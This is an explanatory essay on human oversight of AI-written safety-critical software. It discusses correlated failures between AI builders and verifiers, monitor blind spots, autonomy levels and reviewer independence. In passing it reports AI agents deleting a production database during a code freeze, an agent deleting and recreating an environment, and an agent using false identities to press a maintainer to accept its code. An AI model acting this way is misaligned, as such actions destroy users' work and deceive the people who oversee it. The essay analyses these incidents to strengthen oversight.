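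Mixing models helped much more than mixing languages, and asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures coincided more strongly on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are the cases that worry a safety reviewer most. No combination beat the best single model, so a team should choose one good model over several mediocre ones. Both AI studies are preprints, and Nogueira and colleagues tested several small or old models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models will fail less often, but they may not fail more independently.

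### AI models as judges of other models

The voting experiments compare builders with each other, but a reviewer judges someone else's work. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studies this by measuring how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so only agreement above that level is a sign of similarity. The measure also distinguishes models that choose the same wrong answer from models that choose different wrong answers.

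Nine AI judges then marked other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate. Using a different company's model as the judge doesn't necessarily avoid this bias, because it may still make mistakes similar to those of the model it marks.

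Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continued, the most capable verifier would also be among the least independent. But the researchers tested models available by early 2025 on multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for agents writing software in 2026. They also note that they did not establish what causes the correlation.

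There is some evidence for the same worry in code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which made broadly the same coding errors. He concludes that a buyer should measure ρ for each pair of builder and verifier instead of relying on the vendors' names, and again whenever either model changes. He also wants ρ measured separately for each kind of defect, since a verifier may be independent of the builder on memory errors but closely correlated with it on access rights.

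Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required failure rate is extremely low, as it is for the most dangerous software, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. There would be too few failures to count. In the invented example, 10,000 changes would produce about 125 escapes, which is plenty for an estimate. If the true escape rate were one in a million, the same number of changes would probably produce none, and the pump maker would learn very little about ρ.

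### Whether people miss different defects

A human reviewer is useful as a detector only if her weak spots differ from the AI builder's. Ghanem expects them to differ because people and models learn in different ways from different material. He offers no direct measurement of ρ for a human reviewer and an AI builder. His evidence is that small alterations that reliably fool AI classifiers affect people only under severe time limits, and then far less. This evidence concerns perception, which is quite different from reviewing pump software.

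The two missile experiments give a reason to doubt that a human reviewer would catch what an AI builder gets wrong. The students in the 1980s and the agents in 2026 both made mistakes in geometry, and some in each group compared angles by a method that fails only when the numbers are rounded. They were all building software rather than reviewing it, so the experiments don't show that a human reviewer would miss an AI builder's mistakes, but they do suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for both people and AI.

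A reviewer can also lose whatever independence she had. In a controlled study that Ghanem cites, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. A reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming her own view may adopt the machine's assumptions, and she would then be like the person in the last row of the table.

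*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This is a serious problem for any arrangement that lets a person both reject what a machine has passed and pass what it has rejected. But a reviewer who can only reject cannot release a defect that the machines stopped, so she can only reduce the number of defects released, as long as nobody weakens the other checks because she is there. If her judgement is poor, she will reject some good software.

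### Leaving people out of the loop

Some automated systems already do very well without a person. DARPA, the US military's research agency, banned human help in the final of its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and repair security flaws in software. According to Ghanem, the competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers had created for it and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those. They also discovered 18 unknown flaws in real open-source programs, and the average cost was about $152 per task. It would be unreasonable to refuse to use such tools on a pump's software because a person had not supervised every step.

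The systems still left about 26 of the 63 flaws unfound or unrepaired. The contest also measures only one of the two miss rates in ρ. The organisers created the flaws independently, so it shows how often the systems miss other people's defects, but not how often a system would miss defects that it or a closely related system had written. A company whose agents both write and test its code needs to know both rates.

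The same gap affects Robert C. Martin's practice of not reading his agents' code, which he said was the only way to benefit from their productivity. He said he was very confident in the result, partly because of mutation testing. But mutation testing checks whether tests catch errors deliberately added to copies of the code, and these are usually small mechanical slips, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The pump's agent had misunderstood what "delivered" meant, and tests based on the same misunderstanding can still catch every mechanical slip.

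Seemann does not say why Martin later retreated from this setup, so the retreat is no evidence that a serious defect got through.

Seemann earlier objected that having agents check agents leads to an infinite regress. He now sees no inherent barrier to a fully automated process, though he does not claim that one already does better than people. For finding defects, the right standard seems to be whether automation does better than people, and sentiment is not a reason to keep a human reviewer who does not raise the catch rate.

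He is less comfortable about responsibility. He expects people to gamble that nothing will go wrong, and compares this to Denmark's provisional approval of Tesla's supervised self-driving system in June 2026, under which the driver remains ultimately responsible. A release manager could likewise sign for software she has never examined, trusting it because it has always been fine before. The threat of liability can't guarantee that the person who signs the release form has thought about the release.

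Machines can also be given the power to refuse. In *GURU*, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against hard limits, and the decision is based on validated physics, such as a trusted simulation. An action's other merits cannot compensate for breaking a limit. *GURU* keeps language models out of consequential safety decisions, partly because a model may share the blind spots of the one it is judging. For the pump, such a rule could block any command that would take the total dose above 100 millilitres, at any hour and without pressure from a manager.

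People still set the limits in GURU, and its rules, like its human controls, act only once a system is running. A rule can also fail if the quantity it checks is wrong. A rule that took the running total from the faulty pump's memory would allow the dose of 107 millilitres, because the memory would show 100.

### The argument from undecidability

A mathematical proof that no machine could certify another would make the case for a human judge much stronger. Li and colleagues argue that human judgement is a structural requirement of AI systems that serve people, and they support part of their argument with two proofs.

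One proof correctly shows that a monitor can't catch every error if it reads only the system's own record. Suppose an agent has orders to update service A and reaches it through an alias, a name that another system translates into a real address. If the alias points to service B instead, the agent's record may look exactly the same. The monitor has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A second monitor or a person reading only that record would have the same problem. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the record, such as the authenticated identity of the service, and a machine can look that up as well as a person can.

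The other proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program Q, one can build a system that pursues its authorised goal while simulating Q one step at a time, and switches to a different goal if Q ever stops. The system therefore keeps its authorised goal forever exactly when Q never stops. A certifier that could always decide whether such a system keeps its goal forever would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Combining several certifiers does not help, because together they amount to one larger program.

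This limit applies to every computable procedure, and nobody has shown that people can exceed it. If a computer could in principle carry out human reasoning, the theorem applies to the human reviewer too. If not, someone would still have to show that the reviewer can use the extra ability to settle these cases reliably. The theorem calls for an ability that no computer has, and Li and colleagues concede that showing people have it "requires a separate argument".

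The theorem also concerns a much harder task than a release decision. Its certifier must answer yes or no about every system in a very broad class, over an unlimited future. An infusion lasts for hours or days, and Li and colleagues accept that simulation can check any fixed period for the systems in their proof. They also exempt checkers that may abstain. If the specification and assumptions are right, a checker that approves only programs it can prove correct will never wrongly approve one. It will refuse some sound programs, but no theorem rules out such a checker. Undecidability is therefore a reason to let checkers refuse programs, but it does not justify preferring human checkers.

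### Decisions that belong to people

Li and colleagues ultimately base the human role on authority. They argue that a goal belongs to the person or institution entitled to set it, and that a machine doesn't gain the right to change the goal by applying it perfectly. Ghanem takes a similar position, granting what mixed models, analysis tools and proofs can do but leaving people with three functions: owning the specification, answering for the result and halting the system.

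Owning the specification matters most for a veto. Every automated check compares the software with a stated property, and if that property permits harm, somebody has to decide what the property should have been. Ghanem's claim is about who is entitled to decide, so the owner need not be infallible or cleverer than the AI. An agent might well notice that nurses move a drug to a spare pump during a power cut, and it could draft the missing clause. Someone must then decide whether to delay the release to add that clause, while patients stay on existing software that can repeat a dose. Either choice exposes patients to a risk, and a better test will not determine which risk they should bear.

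Ghanem supports this function by citing Ron and colleagues, who found that the agents' shared failures clustered in hard or ambiguous parts of the missile specification. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the most common shared mistake was bad geometry in a part where the requirement was correct, and a good test would have caught it. The spare pump is a better example because every test derived from the specification would miss it.

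Answering for the result is a legal and organisational function. Ghanem says that under current rules a natural or legal person is responsible, though he accepts that a jurisdiction could choose otherwise. A company is a legal person, so this rule alone does not require any particular human to examine a release. Ghanem adds that accountability requires real authority over how the software is built and checked, so whoever answers for the pump must be able to stop its release.

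His argument for halting starts from an attack in which someone has corrupted training data shared by the models that build, review and test the software. Every check that depends on those models may then pass, and only a control outside them can be trusted. A simple automatic watchdog could do the halting, but somebody would still have to set its thresholds and decide to rely on it. The same reasoning supports a power to refuse software before release, as long as whoever holds that power has evidence from outside the compromised models.

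None of these functions is a veto over releases, but owning the specification means little without one. Suppose the requirement's owner learns about the spare pumps the evening before release. Correcting the document that night protects nobody if the software still ships in the morning, so she needs the power to hold it back. She can have good reason to use that power even if the machines are better than she is at finding bugs.

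This argument also requires less human control than a rule that a person must approve everything. Ghanem says none of his three functions requires approval of individual actions. A pump maker could accept his whole argument and still let machines release a reworded alarm message on their own, if it had measured how often those machines miss the builder's mistakes and could easily reverse the change.

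## Deciding which changes need a human decision

If machines may release a reworded alarm message but not a new dose limit, someone has to sort the changes first. Sending every change to a person can weaken the review. Ghanem expects people who must approve a long stream of mostly sound changes to stop looking closely. He predicts that auditing a sample of low-risk changes after release would catch more problems than approving every one beforehand. He supports this hypothesis with older research on people who monitor automated systems.

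### Five criteria and five levels

Ghanem sorts changes and other machine actions by five criteria. *Consequence* is how severe the harm would be if the change were wrong. *Reversibility* is whether someone can undo the change, and how fast. *Time-criticality* compares the time available for the decision with the time a competent person needs to review the change. *Verifiability* is whether the property that matters can be checked independently of the builder. Proofs and fixed analysis tools score highest, and an AI reviewer counts only if its coincident-failure ratio with the builder is acceptably close to 1. *Adversarial exposure* is whether an attacker could influence what goes into the change, or whether the change touches the models, their training data or the checks themselves.

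Ghanem gives the most weight to reversibility, because an error that someone can undo is only a setback. He describes a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze. The freeze did not prevent the deletion, but the platform could restore the data from a snapshot.

Together, the criteria set the highest level of autonomy a machine may have.

| Level | Who does what | When Ghanem allows it |
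|---|---|---|
| L0 | A person does the work, perhaps with information from a machine | Always |
| L1 | The machine proposes, and a person decides and acts | No independent check exists, and the harm could be serious or an attacker could interfere |
| L2 | The machine acts once a person has approved that particular change | The harm could be serious or hard to undo, and there is time for a review |
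| L3 | The machine acts alone within limits a person approved in advance, and a person audits a sample | There is no time for a review, but the change is reversible or independently checkable; or it misses just one condition for L4 |
| L4 | The machine acts alone, and people find out afterwards, if at all | Harm is low, undoing is fast and automatic, an independent check exists, and attackers have little influence |

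At L2 and below, a person decides on each change and can reject it before release. At L3, the release may already be under way when she steps in, so she halts the software rather than rejecting it. Ghanem reserves some decisions for people regardless of the criteria. They include changing the specification, changing the limits within which a machine may act, accepting residual risk, disabling a control, and replacing a model that builds or checks the software.

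A change can meet the conditions for more than one level. One that could do serious harm, but is easy to reverse, well checked and safe from attackers, misses only one condition for L4, so it qualifies for L3. If there is time for a review, it also qualifies for L2. A maker of high-consequence systems should choose the lower level. Ghanem leaves each organisation to define "low" and "high", so two companies could assign the same change to different levels.

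### Sorting three changes

Suppose an agent proposes three changes to the pump's software, none of them urgent. One changes the date format in the maintenance log. Another alters the authorisation check, which controls who may change a pump's settings over the hospital network. The last raises the maximum the pump will deliver from 100 to 120 millilitres.

| | Log format | Authorisation check | Dose limit |
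|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low | High: an outsider could alter a dose | High: an overdose can kill |
| Reversibility | High | Low once someone has misused the access | Low once the drug is in the patient |
| Independent check | Compare old and new logs | Partial: tools cannot tell who ought to have access | None for whether 120 is safe |
| Exposure to an attacker | Low | High | Low |
| Result | L4 | L2 at most | A person always decides |

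The log edit is L4 only if nothing important reads the log. If the hospital's monitoring system uses the log's dates to detect a stalled pump, the new format could silence an alarm, so the edit needs a person's decision. An article on the community site of the IET, a professional body for engineers, advises teams to sort changes by the impact of failure rather than by the number of lines. A one-line change to access rules may deserve more scrutiny than a long update to the documentation.

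Ghanem explicitly caps AI-written authorisation code at L2. He notes that analysis tools cannot judge authorisation logic, whose correctness depends on what someone intended. A company with no other independent check would have to drop to L1, but a person makes the decision at both levels.

The new dose limit is a change to the specification, so an agent may draft it but not decide on it. If the agent rewrote the code that enforces the old limit without changing the limit, the change would be L2 at most. Ghanem wrote his framework for software security and says that physical systems, where harm is often irreversible, need a separate treatment of consequence. Applying the framework to a pump extends it beyond its intended use, which is another reason to choose the lower level in doubtful cases.

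For changes that can wait, the whole scheme reduces to three questions:

1. Does the change alter the specification, a safety control, the machine's own limits or a model that builds or checks the software?
2. If the change is wrong, could it cause serious harm, or harm that nobody can undo?
3. Could an attacker influence the change where no independent check covers the property that matters?

If any answer is yes, a person should decide whether to release the change. Otherwise a machine may release it, and someone should audit a sample of the changes released this way. A certified product must also follow the risk classes in its safety standard.

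Whoever answers these questions can get them wrong. The agent that made the pump save its running total less often would probably have labelled the change routine maintenance. Under the IET article's scheme, a change's author can propose a risk level, but the owners of the affected part can raise it. The article also suggests that some changes, such as those involving payments, permissions, data deletion or irreversible operations, start at medium or high risk. A pump maker could add to that list changes to anything that reads or writes the delivered dose, which would have caught the memory change whatever the agent called it.

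### When a review is worth its cost

Some changes are serious enough to worry about but not obviously worth a day of a specialist's time. For these, it can help to compare the cost of a human review with the expected loss from releasing without one. That expected loss is pL, where p is the chance that a change still contains a harmful defect after every automated check, and L is the loss if that defect reaches use.

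A review costs c. The reviewer detects a fraction d of the defects, so an average loss of p(1 − d)L remains. She also wrongly rejects a fraction f of the sound changes, and each false rejection costs D in delay. Review pays when

pL > c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fD.

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides gives

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D.

The left side is the loss she prevents, and the right side is what she costs.

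Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of changes have a defect, and that a reviewer catches 70% of defective changes and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. If a review costs $2,000 and a false rejection costs $40,000, the expected cost of reviewing a change is $2,000 + (0.05 × 0.99 × $40,000) = $3,980. Review would catch a defect in 0.7% of changes, so it pays when a defect would cost more than about $570,000.

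Out of 10,000 changes, this reviewer would stop 70 of the 100 defective ones and reject 495 sound ones. About seven in eight of her rejections would be mistaken, but she would still save money wherever the loss exceeded $570,000. A manager who judged her only by the share of her rejections that were right might well take away her power to reject changes.

The break-even loss depends heavily on p and d.

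| Chance of a defect (p) | Reviewer detects 10% | Detects 35% | Detects 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $40 million | $11 million | $5.7 million |
| 1% | $4 million | $1.1 million | $570,000 |
| 5% | $780,000 | $220,000 | $110,000 |

Better automated checks lower p, which makes human review harder to justify. Review is also hard to justify when the reviewer only glances at changes, because a low d provides little protection and she still causes delays.

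d should be the person's detection rate for defects that have already passed every other check. The person in the earlier example misses 25% of defects in routine changes and 75% in hard ones. She catches 70% of defects planted evenly across all changes, but only about 27% of those that the first verifier missed, because nearly all of those are in hard changes. Using 27% instead of 70% raises the break-even loss from $570,000 to about $1.5 million.

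Nobody knows p exactly, but a company can calculate how low it would have to be for review to cost more than it saves. With a loss of $10 million and the other figures unchanged, that threshold is about 1 in 1,750. To be 95% confident that p is below it, the pump maker would need a record of about 5,200 comparable changes without a harmful defect. A company without such a record has little basis for skipping the review.

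### Where money is a poor measure

The rule suits a billing system better than a pump. If L includes only what the manufacturer expects to pay in damages, a review may look wasteful only because patients would bear most of the harm. Averages also don't show how harm is distributed. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing one person and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a thousand have the same average number of deaths, but a hospital could reasonably fear the second more.

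Delay can also injure people. To compare like with like, the pump maker can leave out the reviewer's fee and count patients on both sides. Let L be the number a defect would harm, and D the number the old software would harm while a wrongly rejected release waits. With the same p, d and f, review prevents more harm than it causes when

0.007L > 0.0495D,

or when L is more than about seven times D. If a false rejection left two patients to receive double doses, an escaped defect would have to harm more than 14 for the review to be worthwhile. That is a demanding condition, but the pump maker can make it easier to meet by settling disputed rejections quickly, which reduces D.

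When a software change could kill a patient, these calculations are better suited to improving human review than to justifying its removal. The estimates are too uncertain, and patients have not agreed to let the manufacturer trade their safety against its costs.

### Urgent patches

Suppose an attacker is exploiting a flaw in the pump maker's ordering system, causing $50,000 of damage an hour, and an agent has a patch ready. A four-hour review now costs an extra $200,000 in continuing damage, and a false rejection that takes a day to resolve costs $1.2 million. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even loss rises from $570,000 to about $37 million. Few defects in an ordering system could do that much damage, so releasing the patch without a full review is probably right. Doing the same with a patch for the pumps themselves would be much harder to defend, because urgency makes review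 more expensive without making the patch safer.

Ghanem proposes making the human decision earlier. An accountable person approves an "action envelope", which lists what the machine may do at speed and within what bounds. Every action in it must be reversible quickly enough for the organisation to tolerate a mistake. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it.

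For the ordering system, the limits might let an agent install a patch on 1% of the servers if a fixed set of tests passes, and automatically restore the old version if errors increase. Ghanem allows a machine to deploy patches at L3 on roughly these terms. Without the tests or the automatic rollback, he requires a person to approve each patch. Starting with a few servers reduces L because a defect does less damage before the rollback, but it doesn't change p.

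The rollback needs its own test, because two versions that each work correctly alone can still fail when the old one replaces the new one. Suppose new pump software saves the delivered dose in tenths of a millilitre, so it stores 40 millilitres as 400. If the old software is restored and reads 400 as millilitres, it will calculate that the patient has received more than the full dose and stop the infusion.

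Even a tested rollback can't remove a drug that a pump has already delivered. Pre-approved actions on a pump should therefore do little harm if they are mistaken, such as disconnecting it from a compromised network while the infusion continues at the rate the nurse set. A new way of calculating doses would not qualify, however urgent. If the old software is repeating doses in the meantime, the manufacturer can warn wards to check the delivered volume after every power cut. This protects patients during the review and reduces the harm from refusing a change out of caution.

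Limits approved in advance can also grow until they cover almost every change. Ghanem would treat each extension as a decision for the accountable owner and record the name of whoever made it.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in early March 2026, and press reports soon linked them to AI coding tools. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports four high-severity incidents in one week. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* reports about 120,000 lost orders on 2 March and 6.3 million on 5 March.

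The reports described two different approval rules. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, cites a *Financial Times* report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes. Other reports, citing internal documents, described a temporary policy requiring two people to review an engineer's change before it went ahead. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* says the stricter reviews covered about 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect customers.

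Amazon disputes much of this. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. The company also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

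Taken literally, that denial covers the senior sign-off rule but not necessarily a two-person review for everyone working on critical systems, whether or not they use AI, so both accounts could be true. Roytburg also relays the *Financial Times*' claim that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, and that the phrase was gone by the meeting. Someone may have removed it to avoid embarrassment or because it was wrong.

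The larger outage, on 5 March, is weak evidence about AI-written code. The Indian Express reports that a key factor was a production change that someone deployed without approval. Because the change skipped review, the outage can't show whether a reviewer would have caught the fault. It also can't show whether AI makes such faults more common. To find that out, Amazon would have to compare outages per AI-assisted change with outages per human-written change on similar systems. Even a rising number of outages might only mean that engineers were releasing more code.

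The outage is better evidence that an approval rule needs technical enforcement. If the deployment system accepts a change without the required approval, the reviewer can't effectively veto it. Amazon had already tightened this kind of control after a separate incident at its cloud business in December 2025. According to The Indian Express, Amazon's Kiro coding tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon attributed that incident to misconfigured access controls, and its remedies included mandatory peer review for production access.

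The reported list of 335 systems sorts changes by consequence, regardless of who or what wrote them, much as the IET article recommends. Extra review for those systems could easily pay for itself. If each of the 6.3 million lost orders cost Amazon only a dollar, the loss would be about eleven times the $570,000 break-even figure from the invented example. But the list is crude, since a harmless log edit on a Tier-1 system would need the same two reviewers as a change to payments.

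Counting completed reviews would not show whether the policy worked. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, shares an October memo to Amazon's engineers that describes counts of code changes and reviews as deeply flawed measures, although they correlate with useful results for now. According to the memo, long-term outcomes are preferable, but they can arrive late and be hard to separate from other trends. For the 90-day policy, the relevant outcome would be the rate of serious outages on the 335 systems, compared with the rate on similar systems that had no extra review.

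## Choosing who may reject and protecting them from pressure

A deployment system can block every release until a named person approves it, but she may approve whatever the builder sends because she has no time to understand the software or because her manager makes it too hard to refuse. Kang, Yang and Amin (2025), in *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance*, state as a principle that authorised people must supervise, validate or be able to override every critical decision. A company that adopts this principle still has to choose those people and make sure they can reject a release.

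### The right to decide and control over the decision

The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a subordinate proposes a project to a superior who can always overrule him. She overrules him only when she has learned enough to prefer a different project. Otherwise she accepts his proposal, because choosing another project without that knowledge could turn out worse, and he then has real authority without formal authority.

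Let E be the probability that the superior learns what the projects are worth, and e the probability that the subordinate does. Let B be the value to her of the best project, and α the fraction of that value she can expect from the project he prefers. Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The first term covers the cases in which she knows enough to choose for herself, and the second covers those in which she approves what he recommends. Becoming informed is therefore worth (1 − eα)B to her. This value shrinks as the subordinate becomes more competent and his aims come closer to hers. A reviewer whose AI builder is nearly always right therefore has less reason to look closely, so real authority can pass to the builder without anyone deciding that it should.

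Overload has the same effect. Suppose a proper examination of a pump release takes four hours and the reviewer has 20 hours a week. If the agents submit 20 releases in a week, she has formal authority over all of them but time to examine only five properly. The builder effectively decides the other 15. Aghion and Tirole also find that a superior is more likely to rubber-stamp a proposal when the decision is urgent.

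A reviewer who can learn about the software only from the builder has E = 0, so she can expect eαB, which depends entirely on the builder. If the agent's report shows every simulated patient receiving exactly 100 millilitres, nothing in it will lead her to the power cut at 47 millilitres, so although she still has the authority to reject the release, she has no particular reason to.

The basic model assumes that even the subordinate's favourite project won't leave the superior worse off than doing nothing, but a pump release can leave patients much worse off. Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote that if some projects would harm the superior and the subordinate can supply facts she can verify, she can withhold approval until he rules out the harmful ones. So even a reviewer who starts out knowing nothing has some real power, as long as the software stays unreleased until she has seen the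 evidence.

Her power to overrule can also make the builder less forthcoming. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from his superior's may withhold information that would help her investigate. The engineers who run the pump's AI agent might similarly leave unfavorable test runs out of their summary. Her access to the software, the test records and a working pump shouldn't depend on their goodwill.

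### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the O-rings in the boosters' joints slower to seal. The lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight was 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. The Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs what happened next from the participants' testimony.

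The engineers were trying to stop a launch because of the temperature of the joints, which no launch criterion covered. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, pointed this out and said Thiokol was proposing to create a new criterion on the eve of the launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. Someone who wants to reject software that has passed every automated check is in much the same position as the engineers.

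Thiokol had a veto. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the company's recommendation not to launch but would not go against it. A Thiokol manager then asked for a five-minute break, which lasted about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued strongly against launching, and Boisjoly recalled no engineer speaking in favour. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said a management decision was necessary. He told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers then reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board.

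Lund later testified that NASA had always expected Thiokol to show that it was ready to fly, but that this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove it. Boisjoly had no figures for how much the cold increased the danger, and one of the earlier launches on which soot had got past a seal took place at 75°F, so NASA's managers had some reason to question the effect of temperature. But the evidence couldn't prove that the joints would hold either. When evidence is this weak, the outcome depends on which side has to prove its case, and Thiokol's managers let that burden move to the engineers.

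When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, continued to argue for a delay. But NASA's two most senior shuttle officials never heard about the engineers' objections. Mulloy thought the matter had been resolved and was for his own level to handle. Early the next morning, he described Thiokol's concern in much the same way to the director of his NASA centre.

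The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The engineers who understood the danger had no right to refuse, and Thiokol, which did, depended on NASA for business. Lund was supposed to represent both engineering and management, so Mason could ask him to switch roles without removing him from the decision.

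### Separating the reviewer from the schedule

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003, after foam from the external tank damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) called for an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for the schedule or the programme's costs. It would own the technical requirements, verify launch readiness independently and be the only body able to waive a technical standard. Warwick quotes Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins."

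Several of these powers would have addressed problems that preceded the Challenger launch. Mulloy had both imposed a launch constraint because of the O-rings and waived it for six consecutive flights, without the senior officials knowing. The programme did not class O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the shuttle programme's manager received no anomaly reports about it. The Columbia board wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly. Control over waivers alone would not have let anyone stop Challenger because of the cold, since launching in the cold needed no waiver. The independent check of launch readiness comes closer to a veto.

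Software engineers have a more general test of whether a reviewer is independent enough of the developer. Ghanem cites IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, which distinguishes three kinds of independence.

| Kind of independence | For the pump's reviewer | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | She did not help build the software and forms her own view of the problem | She repeats the builder's misreading |
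| Managerial | She chooses what to examine and does not report to whoever set the release date | Her manager tells her to approve |
| Financial | The project does not control her budget | The project cuts her testing when money is short |

Ghanem argues that an organisation can satisfy all three requirements and still miss the same errors as the builder if both use the same AI model. An outside reviewer with her own budget can still repeat the builder's mistakes if she relies on the builder's model to explain the software, so she also needs evidence from another source, such as readings from a scale under the pump.

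The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates the risks of having reviewers work for the company they are checking. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false sensor readings. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. The House transportation committee's 2020 report cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the crashes.

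In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the regulator to approve the people manufacturers choose for this delegated work. It also bars supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with them. The law protects these employees' decisions, but they still depend on the manufacturer for their pay. A pump maker that can't afford an outside reviewer could copy part of this by requiring someone outside the project to approve the appointment of its in-house reviewer and any decision to remove her.

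### What changes when an AI builds the software

The pressure at Challenger could easily recur with AI-written software, because it doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the code. For example, a release date might be approaching and the software might meet every written criterion, but someone has a concern she can't quantify. Her manager might then ask her to prove that the software will fail.

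The objections to launching Challenger, however, came from the builders. Boisjoly had inspected the hardware after earlier flights and had seen the soot between the seals. NASA's task was to let the engineers' knowledge reach the people making the decision. AI-written software may have no engineer who knows it that well. Protecting dissent achieves little if nobody knows the software well enough to object, so the pump maker also has to pay someone to study it closely.

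The pace also differs, since NASA held a formal readiness review about two weeks before the launch and more meetings in the final days, while an agent can have a new version ready within the hour. The reviewer therefore faces the overload problem far more often than NASA's managers did, and a review process designed for occasional launches could leave her approving software she hasn't had time to examine.

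A veto may discourage effort less when the builder is an AI. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. A coding agent won't work less carefully on the next release because someone rejected the last one, but the people who direct it may stop proposing improvements they expect that person to block.

The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* lets each maintainer treat AI-written code like any other contribution, ask for extra testing or reject it outright. Contributors must understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't defend it, a maintainer may reject it without a detailed review. This puts the burden of proof on the contributor, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove their own objections. It also ensures that somebody other than the maintainer has studied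 the code.

Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a person may add the tag that certifies a contributor's right to submit the code, and the person who submits AI-generated code is responsible for reviewing it. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that developers at the 2025 Maintainers Summit agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome.

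A maintainer's discretion to reject code suits an open-source project better than a medical pump company. Someone whose Linux patch is rejected can usually keep running a modified copy, but a hospital ward can't install pump software that the manufacturer refuses to release, and patients may be waiting for the fix. The pump maker should adopt the rule that contributors must defend their work, but its reviewer should have to give reasons for a rejection, and the builder should be able to appeal.

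The agent itself can also pressure a reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that an agent under test used false identities to press a real maintainer to accept its code, and that the maintainer refused. If five people ask the pump's reviewer to hurry, she should be able to confirm that they exist and know which of them have a say in the release.

### One reviewer or two

Adding a second person strengthens a veto if either can reject the software alone, and weakens it if both must agree to reject. Suppose each catches 70% of defects and wrongly rejects 5% of sound releases, as in the earlier cost example, and their mistakes are independent.

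| Who can reject | Defects caught | Sound releases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 5% |
| Either of two reviewers | 91% | 9.75% |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 49% | 0.25% |

Requiring both reviewers to agree before rejecting a release makes the veto weaker than a single reviewer's, though it may look like a safeguard. Anyone who wants the release to go ahead then needs to persuade only one of them. Letting either reviewer reject protects patients better but roughly doubles the false rejections. The 91% figure is optimistic if the two tend to overlook the same defects.

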